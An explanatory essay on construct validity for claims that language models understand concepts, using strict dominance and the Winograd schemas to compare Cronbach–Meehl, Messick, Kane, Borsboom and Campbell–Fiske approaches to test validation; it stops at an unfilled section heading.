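# Construct validity standards for claims that language models understand concepts

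## What it means to claim that a model understands a concept

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of something that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a thing a construct; intelligence and anxiety are standard examples. The idea has become important in artificial intelligence because researchers regularly give a language model a test, report a high score and conclude that the model understands the concept being tested. Understanding is also a construct, because researchers see only the model's answers and must infer understanding from them.

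A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It is first trained to predict the next word in a text. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a model given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" must assign a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes". After each prediction, a separate program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Repeating this many times on text from websites, books and computer code produces what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies.

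A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a scoring rule, usually the share of correct answers. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, one of the best known, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, according to *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by the science journalist Ananya. Despite the word "understanding" in its name, its score only counts correct choices. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the article, objects that outperforming people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from outperforming them at the ability.

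### Where a right answer can come from

Strict dominance, a concept from game theory, is a useful example because it is small enough to define exactly. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Option A strictly dominates option B if A gives the chooser a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In symbols, u(A, s) > u(B, s) for every move s open to the rival, where u is the chooser's payoff.

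| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 1 |
| Option B | 2 | 0 |

Suppose strategy A yields 3 or 1, depending on the opponent's move, and strategy B yields 2 or 0 against the same moves. A strictly dominates B because it yields more against each move. A model that answers correctly may have compared the payoffs move by move, which is using the concept. It may instead have added up each strategy's payoffs and chosen the larger total, 4 over 2. That would be surface matching, which means answering from features that usually accompany the right answer rather than from what makes it right.

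The model may also have recalled the answer. These are the payoffs of a standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, probably the most widely taught game in game theory, with A as betraying one's partner and B as staying loyal. Many textbooks state that betrayal dominates. Researchers call training data contaminated when it includes test items or close copies of them, and a model trained on such data can repeat a verdict without comparing any payoffs. A "yes" earns the same point however the model arrived at it.

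Adding more items that contain a dominant option does not help. If A's payoff is higher than B's against every move, A's payoffs also have a larger total, so a model could answer every such item correctly by picking the option with the larger total. The test needs an item where the option with the larger total is not dominant. Suppose A yields 9 if the rival plays left and 1 if the rival plays right, while B yields 2 either way. A has the larger total, 10 against 4, but it does not dominate B, because B yields more when the rival plays right.

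Even that item can be answered correctly without applying the definition of dominance. A model that compares only worst cases would deny that A dominates B because A can pay as little as 1, while B never pays less than 2. A better item has A pay 5 or 2 and B pay 1 or 3. A then has the larger total, the better best case and the better worst case, but does not dominate B because 2 is less than 3. This item may still miss other shortcuts, since item writers can deliberately guard only against the ones they have thought of.

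### The Winograd schemas

Something similar happened to a test that experts had designed to prevent shortcuts. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), written partly by people who helped build the test, recounts its history. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small," "it" refers to the suitcase.

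A rule such as choosing the nearest noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association could solve, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" appear together in text. The designers thought the remaining pairs would require common sense about things like sizes and motives.

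By November 2019, a model had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 pronoun problems. The best of six systems had scored 58% on closely related problems at a 2016 competition. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was easy to score and easy for people but had not adequately tested commonsense reasoning, not that machines had acquired common sense.

Part of the problem was that some schemas could be solved by word association, which the rules were meant to prevent. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so word statistics point to the answer. Kocijan and colleagues report that Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273.

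Human annotators picked out those 37, but a model can exploit patterns that no annotator would notice. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, therefore cut the sentences down until they made no sense. One version deleted both candidate nouns, leaving a string like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and another kept only the fragment around the pronoun. RoBERTa scored 89.7% on the intact sentences and 60.7% and 64.9% on the shortened versions, where chance is 50%.

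That proves there were cues, but not that they produced the whole score, because 65 is well below 90. Elazar and colleagues attribute much of the rest to extra training on some 40,000 similar sentences. When they tested models without that training, and gave a point only for getting both twins right, every model performed at chance. This is good evidence that those models had not picked up the skill from general text. It is weaker evidence on whether the extra training taught models common sense or how to handle the format.

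Contamination also played a part, though apparently a small one. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched the training text of two models for sentences resembling the test items. On the original schemas, the model BERT correctly answered 79.2% of the items with a match and 69.5% of the others, though only 53 items had a match. Across models and test sets, the gap ranged from about 3 to 10 points. Exact copies did not seem to help. A copy leaves the pronoun as ambiguous as before, whereas a similar sentence about somebody who could not lift a heavy box points to the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) flagged 45% of the Winograd items as possible overlaps for GPT-3, a larger model, and found performance only 2.6% lower on the unflagged items.

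These models are far weaker than today's, so their scores shouldn't be applied to current models. But the flaw was in the test, and a perfect score from a current model would leave the same doubt about how it reached its answers.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks "Does this model understand strict dominance?" could be asking whether a language model could understand anything at all, asking what "understands strict dominance" ought to mean, or asking for a measurement. People tend to argue about one of these using evidence that is relevant to another.

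In a 2022 poll of language-processing researchers, 51% of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), which cites the poll, splits the dispute into further questions. One is whether it is a category error to talk of such systems understanding at all. Another is whether they build something like human concepts, meaning internal models of how things work that let a person generalise, reason about what would have happened otherwise, and explain. A third is whether enormous webs of correlation could provide the same abilities by other means, in which case "shortcut" may be the wrong word for them.

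Mitchell and Krakauer's survey does not define understanding, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a framework built on questions, answers and explanations, points out. Mitchell still declines to define it. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked her what would count as evidence of understanding. She mentioned a philosopher who had distinguished 25 types and doubted that there is any single real one. She prefers to speak of dimensions of understanding. A chatbot, for example, can write a coherent short story and then fail in weird ways at questions about it. She suggested that deep understanding might just be understanding along many dimensions at once.

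That is sensible, but it gives little guidance to someone marking a model's answers. For a single concept, we can say more narrowly that a model understands concept C to the extent that its answers depend on the condition that makes C apply, across the cases where C is in question. For strict dominance, that condition is the move-by-move comparison. This reading allows for degrees of understanding and leaves open whether the model is conscious. Someone who thinks understanding also requires a body or intentions can accept this dependence as necessary but not sufficient.

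### Can text alone supply meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they think understanding requires. They call the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds and bytes, form. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that the expression can evoke. On their account, to understand an expression is to recover i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Text contains expressions but not intents, so the pairs are missing from the training data, and more text of the same kind will not supply them.

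"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can keep up small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. But when A is facing a bear with only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help, because it never learned to connect the word "stick" to actual sticks.

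Bender and Koller's drier version of the argument may be more persuasive. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no compiler and no record of any program's inputs and outputs, then asking it what a program outputs. Their point is that the request is unfair, because the data never included what programs do. They concede that real code collections include unit tests, which list inputs and expected outputs, but they count these as partial grounding that goes beyond form.

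This concession exempts any system whose training includes such extras. The chatbots that people test today have learned from human rankings of their replies, and many have also learned from images. So the argument applies clearly to a base model trained only on text, but much less clearly to these chatbots.

Philosophers have also attacked its account of meaning, and Millière and Buckner survey their replies. Some hold that a word refers to a thing through the chain of past uses linking the two, and that a model may inherit this link from human text. Others hold that meaning lies in a concept's role among other concepts, and that text contains abundant information about this role. The second reply looks strong for strict dominance, which is a relation between numbers and has no physical object to refer to. Millière and Buckner doubt, however, that statistical correlations between words amount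 to the inferential roles the theory needs.

### Is the right behaviour enough?

The opposing view is that a system understands if it behaves in every relevant way as if it does. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this the duck test. The best support for it is how people judge each other. A teacher checks whether a student has grasped dominance by asking a question, changing the payoffs and asking again, without inspecting the student's brain. Anyone who demands more of a machine should explain why. Defenders quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, so the lack of a body cannot rule out intelligence. The critic who quotes them finds this reply weak and rejects its charge of bias towards humans.

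The behaviour has also become harder to dismiss. Strogatz brought up an AI system's recent solution of the unit distance problem, a long-standing question from Paul Erdős. The solution connected two parts of mathematics in a way that hadn't been tried. Mitchell called that creative, but added that nobody knows how the system did it.

The classic objection is that a system can behave as if it understands without understanding anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table. Millière and Buckner answer that language models are not such machines, since they produce text absent from their training data and have limited capacity to memorise. The more practical difficulty is deciding which behaviour would show understanding. A score of ninety per cent on the Winograd schemas once seemed to be enough. Trott, who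 leans towards the duck test, admits that any rule for how many tests a model must pass, and at what score, is likely to feel arbitrary.

The measurement question therefore matters whichever side is right. If behaviour is enough for understanding, the claim depends entirely on the choice of tests, and a flawed test can lead researchers to credit a model with understanding it lacks. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". If they are right, researchers still need to specify what makes a test sensitive enough. Otherwise, as Trott warns, sceptics end up dismissing every test a model passes simply because the model passed it. Bender and Koller call for evaluation across many tasks and close analysis of successes as well as errors.

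People who rely on a model, for example to compare bids in an auction, need to know whether its correct "yes" for "3 or 1" against "2 or 0" helps predict its answer for "5 or 2" against "1 or 3".

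## Three accounts of what makes a measurement valid

Whether a model's answer to one dominance question helps predict its answer to another depends on what the questions measure. Psychologists have argued for about seventy years about what it takes to measure something nobody can observe, and three accounts have had the most influence. In the oldest, researchers define a construct by its predicted relations to other things and then check the predictions. In another, they argue for a particular interpretation of a score. In the most recent and strictest, the construct must exist and cause the differences in scores.

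### A web of predictions

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association had to work out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. For some tests this was easy. An employer can compare scores on a hiring test with how well people later do the job. A personality test offers no such comparison, because nobody can look up a person's real level of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that researchers should say what a construct such as anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs.

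They called the interlocking set of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A law here can be just a statistical tendency. It can connect two observable quantities, two constructs, or one of each. Some of the laws must involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against the network.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an invented test, X. Suppose that students' scores on X correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive one.) X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would also dread failing. Threatening the students' finances instead of their grades would help distinguish the two interpretations, as would comparing X with other measures. In the example, X correlates .45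 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with those last two, so it is fairly safe to reject the ambition interpretation.

They accepted other evidence besides correlations, and thought that changing something and testing again was more powerful than waiting to see whether scores stayed stable. For example, if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, that supports the test as a measure of intellectual ability, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure. Researchers could apply the same check to the Winograd schemas by testing whether the extra training also helped models with other kinds of commonsense problems.

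A network can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose theorists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share is therefore somewhere between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than just calling the test valid.

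Few psychologists have followed this advice. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that most papers vaguely state that their measures have construct validity, as if validity were all or nothing. He reports that where researchers have checked rating scales by several methods, only about 30% to 50% of the variation was valid. So applying this standard to language models means holding them to one that psychology often fails to meet.

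### A network for strict dominance

The network can be small for strict dominance. Suppose a test item lists the payoffs of two options, A and B, and the model must answer whether A strictly dominates B. If the score measures understanding, models that score higher should also be better at crossing out dominated options in larger tables, naming the rival's move that disproves a false claim of dominance, and making up a table in which one option dominates another. These tasks all depend on comparing the options' payoffs for each of the rival's moves. A model must be able to compare two numbers to do this, but one that can tell that 2 is less than 3 may still fail.

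The score should not depend on how much game-theory trivia the model knows, such as who first described the prisoner's dilemma, or on how well it adds long columns of figures. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so almost any two scores will correlate across a mixed group of models. So it is fairer to predict that, among models of similar general ability, those that know more trivia do no better on dominance.

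The most informative part of the network concerns interventions. In the textbook game, A yields 3 if the rival plays left and 1 if the rival plays right, while B yields 2 or 0. If B's payoffs are swapped so that it yields 0 or 2, A no longer dominates, because A yields 1 and B yields 2 when the rival plays right. Each option still has the same pair of payoffs, so any rule that reduces them to one number without regard to the rival's move, such as the total, the best case or the worst case, must give the same answer before and after the swap. A model that recognises the four numbers and recalls that betrayal dominates will also keep answering that A dominates.

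| What the tester does | Model compares move by move | Model goes by totals | Model recalls the textbook verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about A: 3 or 1, B: 2 or 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swaps B's payoffs to 0 or 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adds 10 to both left-hand payoffs (A: 13 or 1, B: 12 or 0) | Yes | Yes | A guess |
| Asks which move spoils dominance after the swap | Right | A guess | A guess |
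| Asks which option to cross out: A: 6 or 5, B: 5 or 4, C: 0 or 8 | B | C | A guess |

In the last row, A beats B against both moves, so B should go. C has the lowest total but is the best option when the rival plays right.

The swap rules out many shortcuts at once, including ones the item writer never thought of, but not all of them. A model that looked only at the right-hand payoffs would answer both versions correctly, so the tester has to vary which move spoils the dominance. The tester should also repeat the swap with unfamiliar numbers, because the swapped table looks like one player's side of a coordination game, another common textbook example, and a model might recall the answer to that.

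Cronbach and Meehl add that public validation is impossible unless people accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers disagree at least as much about "understanding". Someone who thinks that understanding dominance includes being able to explain it would add a link to this network, and could reasonably reject a test that satisfies everybody else. Publishing the network along with the score would let readers see which meaning of the word the evidence supports.

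### An argument for an interpretation

Samuel Messick shifted attention from the test to what people do with its results. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Cronbach and Meehl had partly anticipated this view when they wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, one set of dominance questions might support the claim that a model can mark first-year homework but not the claim that it can compare bids in an auction.

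Messick describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a dominance test made up entirely of two-by-two tables would. The second is irrelevant variation, in which something other than the construct causes differences in scores. This can make a test too hard, as when a science exam demands a lot of reading or a payoff table loses its columns when converted to plain text. It can also make a test too easy. Messick's examples are clues in an item's format and material the test taker already knows, such as a sight-reading piece a musician has played before. Messick was writing about people, but these examples correspond closely to surface matching and recall in language models.

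He sorts the evidence under six headings:

- Content evidence for a dominance test would establish that its items cover tables of different sizes, with and without a dominant option.
- Substantive evidence concerns process, here whether the model really does compare payoffs move by move.
- Structural evidence justifies the scoring, for instance a rule that gives a point only if the model gets both halves of a swapped pair right.
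- Generalisability is about whether the score holds up across other items, settings and occasions.
- External evidence consists of the correlations, and absences of correlation, that a network predicts.
- Consequences are what happens when people act on the scores.

Consequences are the most disputed part of Messick's account. For Messick, harm from using a test counts against its validity only when the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement, as when a company rejects a capable model because the test garbled the tables. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether it supports a particular use. Cizek's separation seems right for claims about understanding. Whether a company should let a model screen bids depends partly on the model's price and the consequences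 of a mistake, but neither affects whether the model understands dominance.

Michael Kane turned this approach into a more definite procedure. The researcher sets out the chain of inferences from a test taker's answers to a conclusion or decision, then checks whether the chain is complete and each inference is plausible. Suppose a company wants to let a model screen auction bids because it answered 36 of 40 dominance questions correctly.

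*Scoring* is the inference from the model's replies to the score of 36. It assumes that the replies are marked correctly. A marker who looks only for the word "yes" will wrongly give credit to a reply that says "yes" but then compares one column and ignores the other.

*Generalisation* is the inference from 36 out of 40 to a score of about 90% on all questions of that kind. If the company drew the 40 questions independently and at random, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. More questions would shrink the margin but would not fix a test in which every question contained a dominant option.

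*Extrapolation* leads from test questions to real bids, which may arrive as pages of legal prose with the prices scattered through them.

The *decision* uses the model's expected performance on bids to justify letting it screen them. It assumes, among other things, that the company can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

None of these inferences is about understanding. Some language testers add another, called explanation, which goes from the expected score to the ability behind it. "This model understands strict dominance" is an inference of this kind, and to defend it, a researcher would have to rule out totals and recall as explanations of the 90%. The company can justify its decision without any claim about understanding if it has tried the model on plenty of its own past bids and future bids resemble them. Spelling out the chain of inferences helps show when a smaller claim is enough,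 which is useful because people often make a bigger one than they need.

### A cause behind the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think all this makes validity much too complicated. For a test to be valid for measuring an attribute, they require only that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variations in the results.

Denny Borsboom made an earlier version of their argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He asks readers to imagine measuring the loudness of thunder. The readings might correlate perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and on how far away it is, but someone who measures thunder is not measuring lightning. Similarly, height and weight correlate about .80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does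 not measure height. Measurement has a direction, from the thing in the world to the reading on the instrument, whereas correlation is symmetric and found nearly everywhere.

Borsboom also separates validity from validation. He holds that a test is either valid or not, with no degrees in between, and that validation is how researchers find out which. On this view, Cronbach and Meehl's network and Messick's six headings are useful guides to validation, but their followers have mistaken them for accounts of validity.

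On the causal account, a dominance test measures understanding only if something in the models makes the move-by-move comparison and differences in that comparison cause the differences in their scores. If models pass by adding up payoffs instead, the test is invalid, however well its scores correlate with other measures. This requirement is clear but hard to check from answers alone.

Claims about a single language model raise a further complication. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden discuss the unobserved quantities that statistical models of tests use to represent attributes. They argue that the causal relation in a statistical model of differences between individuals applies to those differences, not to what happens inside any one person. To draw a conclusion about one person, a researcher has to represent the process within that person.

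"This model understands strict dominance" is a claim about one model. If researchers tested fifty models and every correlation came out as the network predicts, they would learn something about why models differ, but not how any particular model reaches its answers. The swap is better evidence for this claim because it compares a model with itself.

Borsboom writes that if researchers could change an attribute at will and produce exactly the predicted change in answers, they would have "the strongest possible evidence" for a test's validity. His example is changing a person's attitude towards the United Nations by just enough to move their expected score on one question from .90 to .92, which nobody knows how to do. Language models are easier to experiment on than people, because researchers can copy a model, retrain the copy or alter its internal activity, and then give both versions the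 same test.

### The case for networks

Freiesleben (2026) compares the three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* and concludes that the oldest suits language models best. The paper mainly concerns broad abilities such as reasoning, and in it Freiesleben recommends a four-step procedure.

1. Draw the network before writing any test. The researcher specifies which tasks make up the capability and how it should relate to other capabilities. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top.
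2. Build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items should represent the task and be independent of the models under test, which contamination would prevent. Two separately built benchmarks for the same task should agree. If the score is standing in for some real-world skill, it should predict that skill.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for the capability, compute it for many models, and see whether the correlations match the network. Reasoning should rise with working memory and have no relation to emotional intelligence.
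4. Where the data and the network conflict, revise one or the other and repeat the process.

The objection to the causal account is that it requires too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess morality, for example, as an internal attribute rather than merely behave in certain ways. Research on model internals has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, and Freiesleben's examples are addition, the Golden Gate Bridge and facts about Paris. If researchers had to prove that a capability exists inside a model before speaking of it, they could hardly speak of capabilities at all, though such talk helps describe and predict what models do. The objection to Messick and Kane is that they explain how to defend an interpretation but offer little help in working out what the construct is. Freiesleben notes that Kane himself thinks claims about theoretical constructs typically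 need a network to support them.

This seems right about reasoning and morality, but less so about strict dominance, which is closer in scope to addition than to morality. We can at least say what a mechanism for strict dominance would have to do, which is to compare A's payoff with B's for each move and answer "no" unless A's is higher every time. Researchers could therefore look for the mechanism that the causal account requires.

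Usefulness is also a weaker argument for validity than it looks. Borsboom points out that the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale comes in a big, heavy box that would be useful for hitting people on the head. Nobody considers the test more valid for that reason. Attributing capabilities to models is useful because it predicts their behaviour in new cases, but researchers still have to show that it does.

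Borsboom's more serious objection is that psychological networks are too loose to identify any one attribute. If intelligence is whatever rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour, many other things will qualify too. Freiesleben gives two replies. The first is that language-model research shows that terms can often be characterised by their relations to other terms. That may be true of word meanings, but it doesn't follow that a particular set of correlations identifies a single capability. The second is that networks for models can be much denser, because a researcher can easily run another benchmark on the same model, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. This is a good point, but extra correlations help only if the theory predicted them and its rivals did not.

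### Whether correlations are enough

Borsboom writes that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben accepts that a match between network and data does not prove that a cause exists, but argues that such a cause would produce systematic correlations, so the match is at least necessary for there to be one. If there is no such cause, the match still gives some justification for describing models in psychological terms.

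Even "necessary" is slightly too strong. Cronbach and Meehl mention a case in which two tests of the same construct barely correlate because a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. The bigger problem is that two tests can agree for the wrong reason. Suppose a researcher pairs the yes-or-no dominance test with a crossing-out test. In every table of the crossing-out test, the dominated option happens to have the lowest total, and in every yes-or-no item where A has the larger total, A dominates. A model that goes by totals will do well on both tests. The two scores could correlate almost perfectly across models, and neither would measure understanding.

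Borsboom's objection is more damaging to the procedure in Freiesleben's third step, which relies on correlations across a leaderboard, than to the network that Cronbach and Meehl described, which allowed for experiments. When a tester swaps only B's payoffs and the model's answer changes, the swap is the obvious cause. If "understands" means that a model's answers depend on the condition that makes the concept apply, repeated swaps test that dependence directly. They don't show what inside the model is responsible, so the stricter kind of validity that Borsboom and colleagues define still requires evidence from the model's internals.

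### Networks borrowed from people

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human minds, and abilities may not be related in the same way in a language model. Freiesleben concedes this but would still start with the theory, because people who hear that a model can reason assume that it also has the other abilities that go with reasoning in a person. A network taken from human psychology keeps the technical meaning of "reason" close to what those people will understand, and researchers can revise the network as results come in.

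Thermometers are a good precedent for starting with a human standard and later replacing it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold. Thermometers turned out to give more regular results than touch, but touch stopped being the standard only after physicists developed a good theory of heat that explained why. Researchers have no comparable theory of language models, so for now a surprising correlation between two of a model's abilities is difficult to interpret.

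Strict dominance is in a better position because most of the predictions in its network do not come from psychology. Anyone who knows that A fails to dominate B, and knows it for the right reason, can name a move against which A does no better than B. That follows from the definition, so it applies to any reasoner, including a language model. The prediction that people who are good at dominance problems also have good working memories is, if true, a fact about people. A researcher who includes both kinds of prediction in one network should at least label them, because a failed prediction should be treated differently depending on its kind.

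### When the theory and the test disagree

A prediction about a test score follows only from several assumptions taken together, so a wrong prediction shows that at least one of them is false without showing which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a case in which paranoid patients' answers to the Rorschach inkblots lack the signs that the orthodox theory of paranoia predicts. The theory may be wrong, or the inkblots may not measure what psychologists think they do. The result shows only that the link between the two is unreliable, and Cronbach and Meehl add that the experiment itself may have been faulty.

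Suppose a model gets 96% on yes-or-no dominance questions but names the spoiling move only 40% of the time. The yes-or-no questions may not measure understanding. Judging dominance and naming the spoiling move may also be separate abilities in language models, in which case the network should not connect them. Or the model may have answered "the second column" when the marking program accepted only "right".

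Freiesleben would often begin by doubting the benchmark, because benchmark design is still immature. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a researcher who likes the conclusion that a model understands could use it to blame the benchmark for every failure while accepting every success. Researchers may also be tempted to trust the test over the theory. Cronbach and Meehl allow a test developer to decide in private that a theory must be wrong if it conflicts with the test, but warn that "This way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to use a better theory.

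In the dominance case, the researcher can read fifty of the model's replies to find out whether the marking program is at fault. If it isn't, the researcher can then run the swap. A model that keeps saying "yes" after the swap was probably never comparing payoffs move by move, and the 96% came from easy questions. The researcher should give up the link between judging and naming only as a last resort, because that link comes from the definition of dominance, and without it "understands dominance" no longer has its original meaning.

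Freiesleben mentions that some studies suggest language models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Here it makes more sense to suspect the nomological network as well as the benchmarks. The two abilities go together in people, who have to hold a problem in mind while they work on it, but a model can usually refer back to the whole problem at every step. Whichever the researcher revises, Cronbach and Meehl would insist on new data before publishing the revision, since anyone can adjust a network to fit existing results.

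## Comparing several concepts across several methods

A score on a test of strict dominance depends partly on the form of the questions. A model that tends to answer "yes" whatever the question will do badly on yes-or-no questions about dominance and about everything else. A researcher who tests one concept with one kind of question cannot tell how much of the score comes from the concept and how much from the form of the question. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore proposed measuring at least two traits (their word for constructs on which people differ) by at least two methods each, and putting all the correlations between the scores in one table.

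They wanted discriminant as well as convergent evidence because anyone who proposes a new construct intends it to differ from existing ones. If a test of social intelligence ranks people much as a vocabulary test does, it may not be measuring a distinct ability, even if its results match those of other social intelligence tests.

### The matrix, cell by cell

Campbell and Fiske illustrate the method with made-up correlations for three traits and three methods. Two of each are enough to explain the cells.

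| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, method 1 | (.89) | | | |
| B, method 1 | .51 | (.89) | | |
| A, method 2 | .57 | .22 | (.93) | |
| B, method 2 | .22 | .57 | .68 | (.94) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, or how closely a measure agrees with a near-repeat of itself. The two values of .57 are correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske call these the validity diagonal. The .51 and the .68 are for different traits measured by the same method, and the two values of .22 are for different traits measured by different methods.

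Both .51 and .22 are correlations between A and B, and the main difference is that the first pair shares a method. If the tests are about equally reliable, the gap between the two numbers indicates method variance. Campbell and Fiske then give four criteria for judging a matrix:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and highly enough to be worth pursuing. Here they correlate at .57.
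2. That correlation should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method. Here .57 beats .22. This looks too obvious to mention, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed it.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Trait A passes under method 1, where .57 beats .51, but fails under method 2, where the two traits correlate at .68.
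4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whatever the methods. Checking this takes at least three traits. In the full table, A and B correlate more closely with each other than either does with the third trait, in every block.

The first criterion concerns convergent evidence and the other three concern discriminant evidence.

The methods should be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways, with a continuum between them. Asking a dominance question again with the players' names changed is close to the reliability end. Asking the model to make up its own payoff table is much closer to a second method.

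The classic failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of the subtests into a matrix, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods. The three social measures (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated with each other at only .23 to .31. Their correlations with alertness measures that used a different method should have been lower than this, but ran from .29 to .40 and, with one small exception, were at least as high as the social correlations they were compared with. Sense of humour, for example, correlated .31 with recognising mental states but .40 with ordinary vocabulary. The scores gave little reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability.

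An experiment on rats shows method variance clearly. Measures of hunger and thirst taken on an activity wheel correlated at .87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest (.83 and .92). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only .48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. The wheel measures barely distinguished hunger from thirst, and anybody who had used only the wheel might have concluded that they were the same drive.

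### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them, so a weak correlation may just mean that one of the tests is too short. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

In the made-up matrix, the .57 for trait A becomes .57 / √(.89 × .93), or about .63, and the .51 becomes about .57. The changes are small because the tests are reliable.

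The correction matters more in a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which Campbell and Fiske also reanalysed. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings had a reliability of .82 but the test scores only .28, and correcting for this raises the correlation to about .27. Correction also raises the correlation between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty, from .74 to .91. Unreliability explains some of the weak agreement between the methods, but not why the ratings failed to separate courtesy from honesty.

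The correction also can't remove method variance, because method variance is repeatable. A model that tends to say "yes" will do so on the next test too. With the randomness in its output turned off, a language model usually gives the same answers to the same questions, which makes its reliability seem nearly perfect. It's better to estimate reliability by giving the models two sets of different questions of the same kind and correlating the scores.

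### An invented matrix for two concepts

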